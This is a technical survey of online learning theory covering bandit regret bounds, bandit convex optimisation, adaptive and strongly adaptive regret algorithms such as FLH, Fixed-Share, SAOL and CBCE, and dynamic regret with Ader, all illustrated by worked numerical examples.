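With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound on expected regret is largest at ε = 0.014, where it equals 64. Auer and colleagues state a simpler bound of √(KT)/20, which is 16 here, for any K up to T.

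Neither number exceeds the lower bound of 77 that fair coins alone give for every algorithm, with or without full feedback. The bandit bound is more informative when there are many actions. With 1,000 actions and a million rounds, every bandit algorithm has an expected regret of at least about 7,900 in some environment, while Hedge with full feedback guarantees at most 1,860. No learning rule can therefore limit the increase in regret from bandit feedback to a factor that is a power of ln K.

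Statisticians had proved that regret can grow as slowly as ln T when each action pays out from a fixed distribution. This is consistent with the lower bound because those distributions stay the same as T goes to infinity, so any difference between the actions eventually becomes obvious. In the lower bound, the difference ε shrinks as T grows, so the learner always has just too little time to detect it.

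Exp3's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(ln K). Audibert and Bubeck removed this factor in 2009 with an algorithm whose probabilities fall as a power of the estimated loss instead of exponentially. The rate for adversarial bandits is therefore √(KT). With ten actions, however, √(ln K) is only about 1.5, and the constants matter more.

### What the missing losses cost

The table compares the two guarantees for ten actions and 10,000 rounds, with T known in advance.

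| | Hedge, full feedback | Exp3, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Losses seen per round | 10 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.043 | 0.0068 |
| Guaranteed regret | 107 | 679 |
| Guaranteed regret per round | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Rounds needed to guarantee 0.01 per round | about 11,500 | about 460,500 |

Exp3's regret bound is 6.3 times as large as the full-information bound. The missing information accounts for only a factor of √10, about 3.2. The remaining factor of 2 arises because Hoeffding's lemma, used in the full-information proof, is sharper than the inequality in Exp3's proof. Exp3 therefore needs 40 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

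Regret seems to depend on the total number of losses the learner sees. *Regret Analysis* reports that if a learner can see all the losses, but only in m rounds of its choice, its best regret is of order T√(ln K / m). When m is T/K, this equals √(KT ln K), the same order as Exp3's bound. With ten actions, seeing every loss in a tenth of the rounds is therefore about as good as seeing one loss in every round.

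Sometimes the chosen action's loss also reveals something about the losses of other actions. A user who clicks on one advertisement, for example, would probably have clicked on similar ones. Mannor and Shamir showed in 2011 that K in the regret bound can then be replaced, up to log factors, by the size of the largest set of actions none of which reveals another's loss. If 1,000 advertisements fall into 20 groups of near-duplicates, the bound is roughly the one for 20 actions.

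A learner can also compete with many strategies. Suppose N = 1,000 strategies each recommend one of K = 10 actions in every round. Treating each strategy as an action gives a regret of order √(NT ln N). The Exp4 algorithm of Auer and colleagues instead uses each observed loss to update every strategy that recommended the chosen action. Its regret is of order √(KT ln N), which is ten times smaller here.

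With full feedback, an algorithm can keep its regret on every block of rounds to at most the block's length raised to a fixed power below 1, up to logarithmic factors. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, proved that no bandit algorithm can do this.

### Convex decisions with one number per round

*Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2008) considers a company that decides every week how much to spend on each of d advertising channels. At the end of the week it knows its total profit, but not what it would have earned with a different budget. In this problem, called *bandit convex optimisation*, the learner picks a point x_t in a d-dimensional convex set, the environment picks a convex loss f_t, and the learner sees only f_t(x_t).

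Online gradient descent needs the slope of the loss at x_t. A learner could measure the slope by trying two nearby points, but the loss may be completely different a round later, so it gets only one try per function. Flaxman and colleagues found that a single value is enough for an unbiased estimate of a slightly different slope. In one dimension the method works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin to set u to +1 or −1.
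2. Play x + δu, where δ is a small distance, and see the loss there.
3. Use g = f(x + δu) · u / δ as the estimated slope.

Suppose the loss is (x − 0.2)², the learner is at 0.5 and δ is 0.1. With heads it plays 0.6, sees a loss of 0.16 and estimates a slope of 1.6. With tails it plays 0.4, sees a loss of 0.04 and estimates −0.4. The average estimate is 0.6, which is the true slope at 0.5. In general, the average estimate is the slope of the line joining the points on the loss curve at x − δ and x + δ. This equals the slope at x of a *smoothed* loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss within δ of that point.

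In d dimensions, the gradient estimate is (d/δ) · f(x + δu) · u, where u is a random unit vector. The learner takes a gradient step with this estimate, then projects onto a slightly smaller copy of the set so that the next random step stays inside the set.

A smaller δ makes the smoothed loss more accurate but the estimate noisier. With δ = 0.01 in the example, the two possible estimates are 9.61 and −8.41. They still average 0.6, but are far larger than the slope they measure. If losses are at most 1 in size, the estimated gradient has length up to d/δ. Suppose also that the slope of the losses is at most L and that the set fits in a ball of radius R. The regret is then at most

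R(d/δ)√T + 3δLT + a term for shrinking the set, also proportional to δT.

The first term is the gradient descent bound applied to the large gradient estimates. The second is the extra regret from playing at a distance δ from the intended point and following the smoothed loss instead of the real one. With δ proportional to T^(−1/4), every term is of order T^(3/4). Without a limit on the slope, the losses may rise very steeply near the edge of the set, so the learner has to stay further from the edge, and the rate worsens to T^(5/6).

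For decisions between −1 and 1 and losses with slopes of at most 1, the regret bound after 10,000 rounds is about 4,900, compared with 200 for gradient descent with full feedback. Exp3's estimates are also noisy, but it keeps a √T rate because it rarely plays actions with very noisy estimates. Here the noise affects the learner's estimate in every round and every direction.

The bound also overstates the loss from exploring, which it takes to be proportional to δ in every round. When the loss is a straight line, the effects of playing δ too far to the left and δ too far to the right cancel on average. Exploring adds loss on average only when the loss function curves, and the added loss is then proportional to δ². Algorithms with √T regret use this by exploring more widely where the losses appear to curve less.

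### From T^(3/4) to √T

Proving that √T regret was possible took more than a decade. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues did so for one dimension in *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015), and Bubeck and Ronen Eldan extended the result to every dimension in 2016. Both proofs show that a strategy with √T regret exists, without giving an algorithm for computing it.

Elad Hazan and Yuanzhi Li found the first algorithm with √T regret in 2016, but its bound grew exponentially with d. In 2017 Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee and Eldan found one whose regret and running time were both polynomial in d, and conjectured that d^(3/2)√T was achievable. Tor Lattimore proved in 2020 that d^(5/2)√T is achievable, again without giving an algorithm. In 2024 Hidde Fokkema and colleagues gave an algorithm with d^(7/2)√T regret that uses online Newton steps. Lattimore's book *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024; published by Cambridge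 University Press in 2026) surveys the literature and lowers the algorithmic bound to d^(5/2)√T.

In November 2026, Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues proved a regret bound at the conjectured rate in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret*. The proof came out of discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and they date it to November 1, when the model first judged it correct. A separate manuscript posted under the name mt0-svg reports the same rate for average regret and losses fixed in advance. Bakhtiari and colleagues' bound holds with high probability and also covers adaptive adversaries.

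The last column of the table gives the factor in front of √T for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Year | Work | Dependence on d | Gives an algorithm | Factor at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hazan and Li | exponential | yes | |
| 2017 | Bubeck, Lee and Eldan | polynomial | yes | |
| 2020 | Lattimore | d^(5/2) | no | 100,000 |
| 2024 | Fokkema and colleagues | d^(7/2) | yes | 10,000,000 |
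| 2026 | Lattimore's book | d^(5/2) | yes | 100,000 |
| 2026 | Bakhtiari and colleagues | d^(3/2) | yes | 1,000 |

### How the 2026 algorithm works

The algorithm keeps a Gaussian distribution over points, with mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes its spread in each direction. Each round has four parts.

The first is *Gaussian smoothing*. The learner draws a point X from the cloud and plays it. If X is outside the set, the learner plays the point where the line from the centre to X crosses the edge, and extends the loss outwards from there along a straight line. It then uses the observed value Y to estimate both the slope and the curvature of the loss, smoothed over the whole cloud. In one dimension, with a cloud of standard deviation σ, the estimates are

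slope: Y(X − μ)/σ²  curvature: Y((X − μ)² − σ²)/σ⁴

A high loss far from the mean counts as evidence that the loss curves upwards, and a high loss near the mean counts as evidence against. In the earlier example with loss (x − 0.2)², now with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a learner that draws X = 0.7 sees a loss of 0.25 and estimates a slope of 5 and a curvature of 75. The true values are 0.6 and 2. The estimates average out to these values over many draws, but a single estimate gives the learner very little information.

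The second part is an *online Newton step*. The learner adds a small fraction of the estimated curvature to the inverse of Σ, and moves the mean downhill by an amount that depends on Σ. As curvature accumulates in a direction, the cloud narrows there, and exploring in that direction adds less loss. The total extra loss from exploring is of order √T up to log factors. Each round's extra loss is roughly the new curvature divided by the curvature already accumulated, and the sum of these ratios grows only logarithmically before division by the learning rate. The noise is also under control because the gradient has bounded size when measured in units of the cloud's width.

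The estimates describe the loss well only near the current mean, so the third part keeps the mean inside a *focus region*, the set of points that lie within a fixed number of cloud widths of every mean so far. The region starts as nearly the whole action set and shrinks only as the cloud narrows.

An adversary could exploit this by making one area look good, waiting for the learner to focus on it, and then moving the best point elsewhere. The fourth part is a *restart* rule for this case. In every round the learner checks whether its estimated total loss is already far below that of every point in the focus region. If so, it discards everything and starts again with a wide cloud.

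Restarting adds no regret, because the regret up to that moment is negative. The focus region excludes a point only after the losses have curved upwards between that point and the learner, so the point has already had large losses in earlier rounds while the learner has not. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that when the best point reaches the edge of the region, the learner's total loss is so far below that point's that the test must trigger. Only the rounds after the last restart can add to the regret.

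Earlier algorithms of this type also used Gaussian clouds and restarts, but they estimated a deliberately optimistic substitute for the loss. Bakhtiari and colleagues estimate the smoothed loss directly, and their bound is smaller by a factor of d. The result concerns only the rate, because the stated bound contains a logarithm multiplied by 100 and then raised to the fifth power. Even in one dimension, with the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound exceeds T until T reaches about 10^40. The computation per round also grows, because the focus region is an intersection of as many as t ellipsoids after t rounds.

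### Why convex losses are harder than linear ones

For many years the best known lower bound on regret for convex losses in d dimensions was d√T, which holds even when every loss is linear. When the learner sees gradients, linear losses are the hardest convex losses, because the learner's regret is at most its regret on the tangents to the losses at the points it plays. It was natural to guess that linear losses are also the hardest when the learner sees only the loss of its chosen action.

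Rajaraman and Han (2026) disproved this guess in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*. They proved a lower bound of order d^(4/3)√T when T is at least d^(10/3), using a construction and proof that GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed under their guidance. The bound holds even when the loss function never changes and the learner faces only random noise in its observations.

The construction splits each action into two halves, a and b, with d coordinates each. The loss depends on a target u and a matrix W that the learner does not know, and it is a smoothed maximum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between a and u, minus a constant, so the learner wants to bring a close to u. The second grows with the distance between b and a fixed multiple of Wa. The actions for which this distance is small form a narrow tube through the action set.

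Outside the tube the second term is larger, and the loss contains almost no information about u. The learner must therefore learn W well enough to find the tube before it can learn much about u. Exploring to learn W adds a lot of regret, and so does searching for u with a poor estimate of W, because most plays miss the tube and reveal little. Rajaraman and Han calculate that the best balance between these two sources of regret gives d^(4/3)√T. Linear losses have no curvature, so the learner avoids this problem.

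The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of d^(1/6), ignoring logarithms, which is about 2 at d = 100 and 10 at d = 1,000,000. Rajaraman and Han also show that a learner can match their lower bound on this family of losses, so a stronger lower bound would need a different construction.

For shorter games, with T between d² and d^(10/3), the lower bound is of order √d · T^(3/4). The simple one-point method of Flaxman and colleagues achieves this rate on a ball, so it is optimal in this range up to a constant factor. At d = 100, the range runs from 10,000 to about 4.6 million rounds. Beyond it, the method's T^(3/4) bound stays below d^(3/2)√T until T reaches d⁴, or 100 million rounds at d = 100.

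## Hazan and Seshadhri's adaptive regret

Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, use the following game to explain how a learner with very low static regret can still do badly. The learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 in each of T = 10,000 rounds. For the first 5,000 rounds the loss is (x − 1)², so the best choice is 1. For the last 5,000 it is (x + 1)², so the best choice is −1.

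Follow-the-leader plays the average of all past targets. It starts at 0, moves to 1 after the first round and stays there for the rest of the first half. After j rounds of the second half, the past targets consist of 5,000 targets of 1 and j targets of −1, so it plays (5,000 − j)/(5,000 + j).

| Round | Follow-the-leader plays | Its loss | Loss of playing −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
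| 6,001 | 0.67 | 2.78 | 0 |
| 7,501 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Follow-the-leader loses about 10,002 in total over the second half, or roughly T. The best fixed number for the whole game is 0, which loses 1 in every round and 10,000 in total. Including its loss of 1 in the first round, follow-the-leader has a static regret of only about 2.5. But playing −1 throughout the second half would have lost nothing there.

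Follow-the-leader's small steps keep its static regret logarithmic but also make it slow to adapt. It would need 95,000 rounds of the new loss to get within 0.1 of −1. According to Hazan and Seshadhri, the other algorithms then known to have logarithmic regret, including the online Newton step and Cover's universal portfolio, behave much the same way.

Suppose stock A rises 1% a day for 500 days while stock B stays flat, and then the two swap roles. Over the 1,000 days, the universal portfolio multiplies its money by 146, 99.6% of what the best constant rebalanced portfolio earns. But in the second 500 days it grows only fivefold, while stock B grows 145-fold.

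### Regret on every block of rounds

Hazan and Seshadhri's *adaptive regret* is the largest static regret over any block of consecutive rounds:

max over blocks [r, s] of { f_r(x_r) + … + f_s(x_s) − min over x of [f_r(x) + … + f_s(x)] }

The minimum is inside the braces, so every block has its own best fixed choice. The whole game is one of the blocks, so adaptive regret is never smaller than static regret. In the two-halves game, follow-the-leader has a static regret of 2.5 and an adaptive regret of about 10,002. The commuter with two roads has a static regret of 0.6 over five days and an adaptive regret of 0.9, which comes from days 2 to 4. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, trace the idea back to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994.

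For general convex losses, online gradient descent already has low adaptive regret. Its regret proof still holds if the sum starts at round r instead of round 1, because the distance to the comparator is at most D in any round. So with the fixed step size D/(G√T), the regret is at most DG√T on every block. In the two-halves game this bound is 800, but the learner loses only about 201 in the second half, because it closes 1% of the remaining distance to −1 in each round.

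Exp-concave losses are the difficult case, because √T regret is far from the best possible rate but the algorithms with logarithmic regret take ever smaller steps. By round 5,001 of this game, follow-the-leader's step size is 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for gradient descent.

### Follow-the-Leading-History

Restarting the algorithm when the environment changes would solve the problem, but the learner doesn't know when that happens. Hazan and Seshadhri's solution, *Follow-the-Leading-History* (FLH), starts a new copy of a base algorithm in every round and treats the copies as experts. The copy that starts in round i ignores everything before round i. Suppose the losses are α-exp-concave, and let p_t(i) be the weight of copy i in round t. Each round goes as follows:

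1. Every copy i proposes a point x_t(i), and the learner plays their weighted average.
2. After seeing the loss f_t, the learner multiplies the weight of each copy by e^(−α f_t(x_t(i))) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It adds a new copy with weight 1/(t + 1) and scales the old weights down by a factor of 1 − 1/(t + 1) to make room.
4. It deletes some old copies according to a pruning rule, and rescales the weights again.

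Without the pruning in step 4, the proof that FLH's loss stays close to that of any one copy is short. Consider the copy that starts in round r, and a block that runs from r to s.

1. Exp-concavity means that the loss of the average point is at most −(1/α) ln Σ p_t(i) e^(−α f_t(x_t(i))). The learner's extra loss compared with copy r in round t is therefore at most 1/α times the logarithm of the factor by which the update in step 2 raises that copy's weight.
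2. Adding up these logarithms over the block gives the total growth of the copy's weight from these updates. The weight starts at 1/r and can't exceed 1, but making room for new copies also scales it down by 1 − 1/t in each later round t.
3. The product of the starting weight and these factors is (1/r) · (r/(r + 1)) · … · ((s − 1)/s) = 1/s. The learner's extra loss compared with the copy is therefore at most (ln s)/α.

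The copy started fresh in round r, so its regret on the block is also logarithmic. The total regret is of order (log T)/α on every block. Hazan and Seshadhri (2007) prove in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* that this is the best possible rate.

In the two-halves game the losses are exp-concave with α = 1/8. The copy that starts in round 5,001 guesses 0 and loses 1, then plays −1 and loses nothing more. FLH therefore loses at most 8 ln 10,000 + 1, or about 75, over the second half. The new copy starts with a weight of only 1/5,001, but the copies still playing near 1 lose about 4 more per round, which multiplies their weight relative to the new copy by about e^(−1/2) each round. The new copy outweighs them after about 17 rounds.

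### Keeping only log T copies

Without pruning, the learner would have to run 10,000 copies by round 10,000. The pruning rule, which Hazan and Seshadhri credit to David Woodruff, gives each copy a fixed lifetime that depends on its starting round. If the starting round is an odd number times 2^k, the copy stays for another 2^(k+2) + 1 rounds. Copies that start in odd rounds last another five rounds, and the copy from round 4,096 lasts another 16,385. In round 100, the 15 surviving copies are those from rounds 32, 48, 64, 72, 80, 84, 88, 92 and 94 to 100. In round 10,000, there are 28 surviving copies.

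The copies still running are dense among recent rounds and sparse among old ones. For any block, at least one copy that started in the first half is still running at the end. This is because the largest power of two that is at most half the block's length has a multiple in the first half, and the copy started in that round runs for longer than the whole block.

The regret proof uses this property repeatedly. It finds a copy that started in the first half of the block and survived to the end, and the earlier argument bounds the regret over the rounds since that copy started. The rounds before that start form a block at most about half as long, and the proof repeats the same step on it. The number of steps needed to cover every round is at most about log₂ of the original block's length.

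In the two-halves game, six copies cover the second half. They started in rounds 5,001, 5,002, 5,008, 5,024, 5,120 and 6,144, and each covers the rounds until the next one starts. The regret on each piece is at most 8 ln s + 1, where s is its last round, so the total is at most about 422. This bound is worse than the 75 without pruning, but still far below the 10,002 that follow-the-leader loses.

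In general there are about log T pieces, each with regret of order log T, so the adaptive regret for exp-concave losses is of order (log² T)/α. With the online Newton step as the base algorithm, the computation per round is of order n³ log T for decisions with n coordinates. Without pruning, the regret falls by a factor of log T, but the computation per round grows in proportion to T. Always keeping the copy started in round 1 keeps static regret of order log T.

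For general convex losses, each copy may require a slow computation, such as finding the shortest path through a road network. The 2007 paper uses a method from bandit problems to need only one such computation per round. The learner treats the surviving copies as actions, runs one chosen at random, and uses importance weighting to estimate the losses of all the copies. There are only about log T copies, so the adaptive regret is still of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

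### The test on S&P 500 stocks

Hazan and Seshadhri tested FLH on portfolios with the online Newton step as the base algorithm. Their data came from *Algorithms for Portfolio Management based on the Newton Method* (Agarwal, Hazan and colleagues, 2006) and covered 50 randomly chosen S&P 500 stocks from December 2001 to November 2005, about 1,000 trading days. They drew 100 random sets each of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 stocks, and let FLH and the plain online Newton step trade once every five days. FLH earned one to two percentage points a year more, an improvement they describe as roughly ten percent.

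The comparison does not count trading costs. Hazan and Seshadhri never mention them. They repeated tests by Agarwal and colleagues, who compute wealth as the product of daily growth factors and list transaction costs as an open problem. The omission matters because an algorithm that reacts faster will probably trade more, though neither paper reports how much the algorithms traded. With about 50 trades a year, a gain of 1.5 points is about 0.03% of the portfolio per trade. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the gain disappears once the adaptive version trades an extra 30% of the portfolio each time. If it costs 0.5%, an extra 6% is enough.

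The test is also fairly small, and its 100 random portfolios are far from independent because they all come from the same 50 stocks over the same four years. The theory does not help much at this scale either. With five stocks and 200 trading rounds, n ln² T is already about 140 before constants. Regret here is a difference in log wealth, so a bound that large would allow the investor to lose practically everything relative to the best mix.

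### Fixed-Share and comparators that switch

Earlier work had approached changing environments through comparators that switch. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the learner with the best way of dividing the game into segments and following a different expert in each. Their Fixed-Share algorithm is Hedge with one extra step. After the usual update, every expert gives up a small fraction β of its weight, and the algorithm divides the total equally among all N experts:

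p_{t+1}(i) = (1 − β) v_{t+1}(i) + β/N

Here v_{t+1}(i) is the weight after the multiplicative update. No expert's weight can fall below β/N, so an expert that did badly for a long time can recover quickly when it starts to do well. Under plain Hedge, its weight could be so small that recovering would take as long as the bad period did.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give a bound with explicit constants for losses between 0 and 1. If the comparator may switch at most S times, and the learner sets η and β accordingly, its regret is at most

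√( (S + 1)(T/2) · (ln N + ln(eT/(S + 1))) ).

With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, this is 344 for one switch and 715 for nine, compared with Hedge's bound of 107 against a single expert. A learner could also run Hedge on all of the about 900,000 sequences with at most one switch, treating each as an expert, which would give a regret bound of 262. Fixed-Share has a somewhat larger bound but needs only ten weights.

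Low adaptive regret also implies low switching regret. A comparator that switches S times divides the game into S + 1 blocks and plays one fixed action in each. A learner with adaptive regret R loses at most R more than the comparator on each block, so its total regret is at most (S + 1)R. For the two-halves game, the bounds for unpruned FLH on the two blocks add up to 144. Hazan and Seshadhri note that the converse fails because regret can be negative. A learner may fall far behind the comparator on one block and make up the difference on another, so its switching regret can be low while its adaptive regret is high.

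Adamskiy and colleagues proved that unpruned FLH, with Hedge-style weights over N experts as its base algorithm, makes the same predictions as Fixed-Share with a β that falls as 1/t. They use the logarithmic loss from the portfolio problem and treat each of N stocks as an expert. With a similar switching rate, their exact formula gives a worst-case regret of ln(N − 1) + ln s on any block that starts after round 1 and ends in round s. For ten stocks and s = 10,000, this is 11.4.

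They also proved that Fixed-Share is optimal for this loss, in the sense that for any algorithm, some version of Fixed-Share has worst-case regret at least as low on every block. To do well on every block, a learner must always keep some weight on every expert, because any of them may suddenly become the only good one. That weight adds to the learner's loss in rounds when nothing changes. Fixed-Share makes the best possible tradeoff between this added loss and the regret after a change. A learner can't avoid the tradeoff by accepting high regret on early blocks, since this improves the guarantee on later ones by at most a constant.

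Fixed-Share can also account for switching costs. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) shows that when moving between experts costs up to D, a version of the algorithm has regret of at most √(16Dτ ln(Nτ)) on blocks of up to τ rounds, including these costs. With ten experts, blocks of 1,000 rounds and D = 1, the bound is 384. If D = 10, the algorithm never moves, because the most it could gain on a block is too small to justify the cost. Hazan and Seshadhri's 2007 paper has a simpler option for convex losses, a lazy version of FLH that updates only in a random fraction ε of rounds and repeats its last choice in the others. This multiplies the bound on the regret from combining the copies by 1/ε.

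### Why the guarantee is weak on short blocks

Adaptive regret is a single number that covers blocks of every length. For convex losses in general, and for experts, it is at least of order √T, because the whole game is one of the blocks and the coin-tossing lower bound applies to it. Daniely and colleagues point out that such a bound gives no guarantee on blocks shorter than √T. In a game of a million rounds, a learner with adaptive regret of 1,000 may lose the maximum in 1,000 rounds in a row while some fixed action loses nothing. If the best action changes every 1,000 rounds, this could happen on every block, and the total regret against those actions would be T. Daniely and colleagues mention routing and choosing news headlines as problems where performance on short blocks matters.

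The weakness also affects longer blocks. With 99 switches in a million rounds, the (S + 1)R argument gives a regret bound of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. If the learner's regret on each block of 10,000 rounds were instead about √10,000 = 100, the total would be only 10,000.

Fixed-Share has the same problem because its parameters η and β depend on the block length. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if the learner sets them for blocks of at most τ rounds, its regret on each such block is at most √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)). With ten experts, this bound is about 20 for τ = 100 and about 250 for τ = 10,000. But the setting for τ = 10,000 gives a bound of about 126 on a block of 100 rounds, which is no help because regret there can't exceed 100.

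Exp-concave losses largely avoid this problem, since a bound of order log² T is useful on all but the shortest blocks. Daniely and colleagues note that FLH already satisfies their stronger definition for these losses. Fixed-Share also doesn't need to know the block length for these losses. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) extends a theorem from Hazan's textbook to show that letting β fall slightly faster than 1/t gives regret of order (1/α) log(Ns) on every block that ends in round s.

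### Strongly adaptive algorithms

Daniely and colleagues call an algorithm *strongly adaptive* if its regret on every block of τ rounds is at most the minimax regret of a τ-round game, up to a power of log T. For experts and for convex losses in general, the regret on each block must therefore be at most about √τ, rather than √T.

The *Strongly Adaptive Online Learner* (SAOL) also runs many copies of a base algorithm, but each copy works on a block of rounds fixed in advance. For each k ≥ 0, SAOL divides the rounds from 2^k onwards into consecutive blocks of length 2^k. Blocks of length 4, for example, cover rounds 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. Round t belongs to one block of each length up to t, so 7 copies are active in round 100 and 14 in round 10,000.

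SAOL differs from FLH mainly in giving each copy its own learning rate, η = min(1/2, 1/√L) for a block of length L. In each round, SAOL follows one active copy, chosen at random in proportion to its weight. It then multiplies the weight of every active copy by 1 + η · (SAOL's expected loss − the copy's loss). Copies on short blocks therefore react within a few rounds, while copies on long blocks react slowly, which keeps them from following noise.

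The proof again tracks a total weight. For each copy, let w̃ be the product of its update factors so far.

1. The gains and losses relative to SAOL's expected loss cancel out when weighted by SAOL's probabilities. The sum of all the w̃ therefore grows only when new copies start, and after s rounds it is at most about s log s.
2. No single w̃ can exceed this sum, so the logarithm of any copy's w̃ is at most about 2 log s.
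3. If SAOL's total regret relative to the copy is R, the logarithm of its w̃ is at least ηR − η²L.
4. Rearranging gives R ≤ ηL + (2 log s)/η. With η = 1/√L, this is of order √L · log s.

This covers only the blocks fixed in advance. Any block can be split into such blocks, with lengths that at least double at each step and then at least halve at each step, except that two in the middle may be equal. For example, rounds 1 to 30 split into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The square roots of these lengths add up to 14.5, which is about 2.6 times √30. In general, the sum of the square roots is at most a constant times the square root of the total length. Splitting a block therefore doesn't add the factor of log T that it added for FLH.

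For N experts, the resulting regret on a block of length L ending in round s is of order (√(log N) + log s)√L. Summing over the S + 1 blocks of a switching comparator gives switching regret of order √(ST), up to logarithmic factors, and this does not require knowing S. But the constants in the proof are large. The full bound includes the term 40 log(s + 1)√L. With base-2 logarithms, this term exceeds L at the end of a million-round game unless the block is longer than about 635,000 rounds.

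SAOL has to know what every copy would have lost, so it doesn't contradict Daniely and colleagues' impossibility result for bandits.

### Removing a logarithmic factor

*Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and Wright, 2017) keeps the same blocks but sets the copies' weights differently. Its algorithm, CBCE, treats each copy as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction of it in every round. The gambler wins if the copy does better than the learner. The bet size depends on the results so far, so there is no learning rate to choose. Copies outside their own block are "asleep" and receive no weight.

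The table gives the regret that each method adds to the base algorithm's own regret on a block of length L ending in round s. The last column uses L = 10,000 and s = T = 1,000,000, with natural logarithms and all constants set to 1.

| Method | Added regret | Copies per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLH without pruning | √(T log T) | up to T | 3,700 |
| FLH with pruning | √(T log T) · log L | about log T | 34,000 |
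| SAOL | √L · log s | about log T | 1,400 |
| CBCE | √(L log s) | about log T | 370 |

Pruned FLH's bound is more than three times the length of the block, so it guarantees nothing here. CBCE's bound is smaller than SAOL's by a factor of √(log s), about 3.7.

For experts, CBCE's switching regret is of order √(ST(log N + log T)). Fixed-Share matches this only if S is given in advance; otherwise its bound grows in proportion to S instead of √S. Jun and colleagues also give a version whose regret depends on the loss of the best fixed action on the block instead of the block's length. This is much better when some action has almost no loss. In their experiments on expert problems and on learning distance measures, CBCE outperformed the earlier methods for changing environments.

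## Competing with a moving comparator under convex losses

Strongly adaptive regret gives every block of rounds its own fixed comparator. *Dynamic regret* scores the learner once, over the whole game, against a comparator that may move in every round. For any sequence of points u₁, …, u_T in the decision set, it is

R(u₁, …, u_T) = [f₁(x₁) − f₁(u₁)] + … + [f_T(x_T) − f_T(u_T)]

Dynamic regret is regret against one fixed decision if all the comparator's points are the same, and switching regret if they change at most S times. In the two-halves game, follow-the-leader has a static regret of 2.5, but its dynamic regret against a comparator that plays 1 and then −1 is about 10,000.

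No learner can keep dynamic regret sublinear against every sequence, so the bounds contain a term that grows with the amount of change.

### Each round's own best decision as the comparator

Many papers consider only the comparator that plays the minimiser of f_t in every round t. No other sequence has a lower total loss, so a regret bound against this one holds against all others. But Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) argue in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* that this comparator is a poor target when the losses are noisy, because following it amounts to overfitting.

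Suppose that in each round the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, a fair coin sets the true number to 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared error. The best guess every round is 0.5, which loses 0.25. Each round's minimiser is the true number, which loses nothing. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always guesses 0.5 has a regret of 2,500 against the minimisers and zero against the best constant guess. A learner that repeats the previous round's true number is wrong half the time and loses about 5,000. Yet this rule's regret against the minimisers is provably at most a constant times the total distance between successive minimisers, which is about 5,000 here.

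### Path length and function variation

The *path length* P is the total distance that the comparator travels:

P = |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂| + … + |u_T − u_{T−1}|

The *function variation* V measures how much the losses change over the game. It is the sum of the largest changes in loss at any point of the decision set between consecutive rounds.

Either measure can be small while the other is large. Suppose the commuter's highway has a delay of 0.2 on dry days and 0.7 on wet ones, the back road has 0.4 and 0.9, and the weather changes every day. The highway is always better, so the best comparator never moves and P = 0. But every loss changes by 0.5 a day, so V is about 5,000 after 10,000 days. For the opposite case, suppose the learner picks x between −1 and 1, and the loss is 0.001x in odd rounds and −0.001x in even rounds. The minimiser moves from one end to the other every round, so its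 P is about 20,000 after 10,000 rounds, while V is about 20.

### Gradient descent with a moving target

Online gradient descent has a bound against moving comparators, and the proof needs only one change. The proof for a fixed comparator u adds up changes in the squared distance between the learner and u, and these cancel except at the ends. If the comparator moves by a distance p, the squared distance changes by at most 2Dp, where D is the diameter of the set. Adding these extra terms gives

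R ≤ (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With the usual step size η = D/(G√T), the bound is G√T(D + P), which is Zinkevich's bound of order √T(1 + P). The learner doesn't need to know P to set this step size, so the bound holds for every comparator sequence at once.

A learner that knew P could do better by taking larger steps when the comparator moves more. The best step size gives a regret bound of G√(T(D² + 2DP)), which is of order √(T(1 + P)).

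Zhang, Lu and Zhou proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. Their adversary divides the game into P/D blocks and plays a separate worst-case game in each. The comparator changes only between blocks, by at most D each time, so its path length is at most P. In a block of L rounds the adversary forces a regret of at least (GD/2)√L, which gives a total of at least (G/2)√(TDP). With D = G = 1, a million rounds and P = 100, the adversary forces a regret of at least 50 in each of 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, for a total of at least 5,000.

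### How Ader avoids having to know the path length

The right step size depends on P, which differs from one comparator sequence to another. Zhang, Lu and Zhou's algorithm Ader ("adaptive learning for dynamic environment") tries many step sizes at once:

1. It runs several copies of gradient descent. The smallest step size suits a comparator that never moves, and each further copy doubles the step size, up to one that suits a comparator crossing the whole set in every round.
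2. It plays a weighted average of the copies' points.
3. After each round it updates the weights as Hedge does.

For a million rounds, Ader needs only 11 copies, because the best step size grows with the square root of P. Some copy always has a step size within a factor of two of the best, which raises its regret bound by only a constant factor. The table shows the regret bounds for a million rounds with D = G = 1.

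| Path length | Gradient descent, usual step | Gradient descent, P known | Ader | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,732 | 4,362 | 500 |
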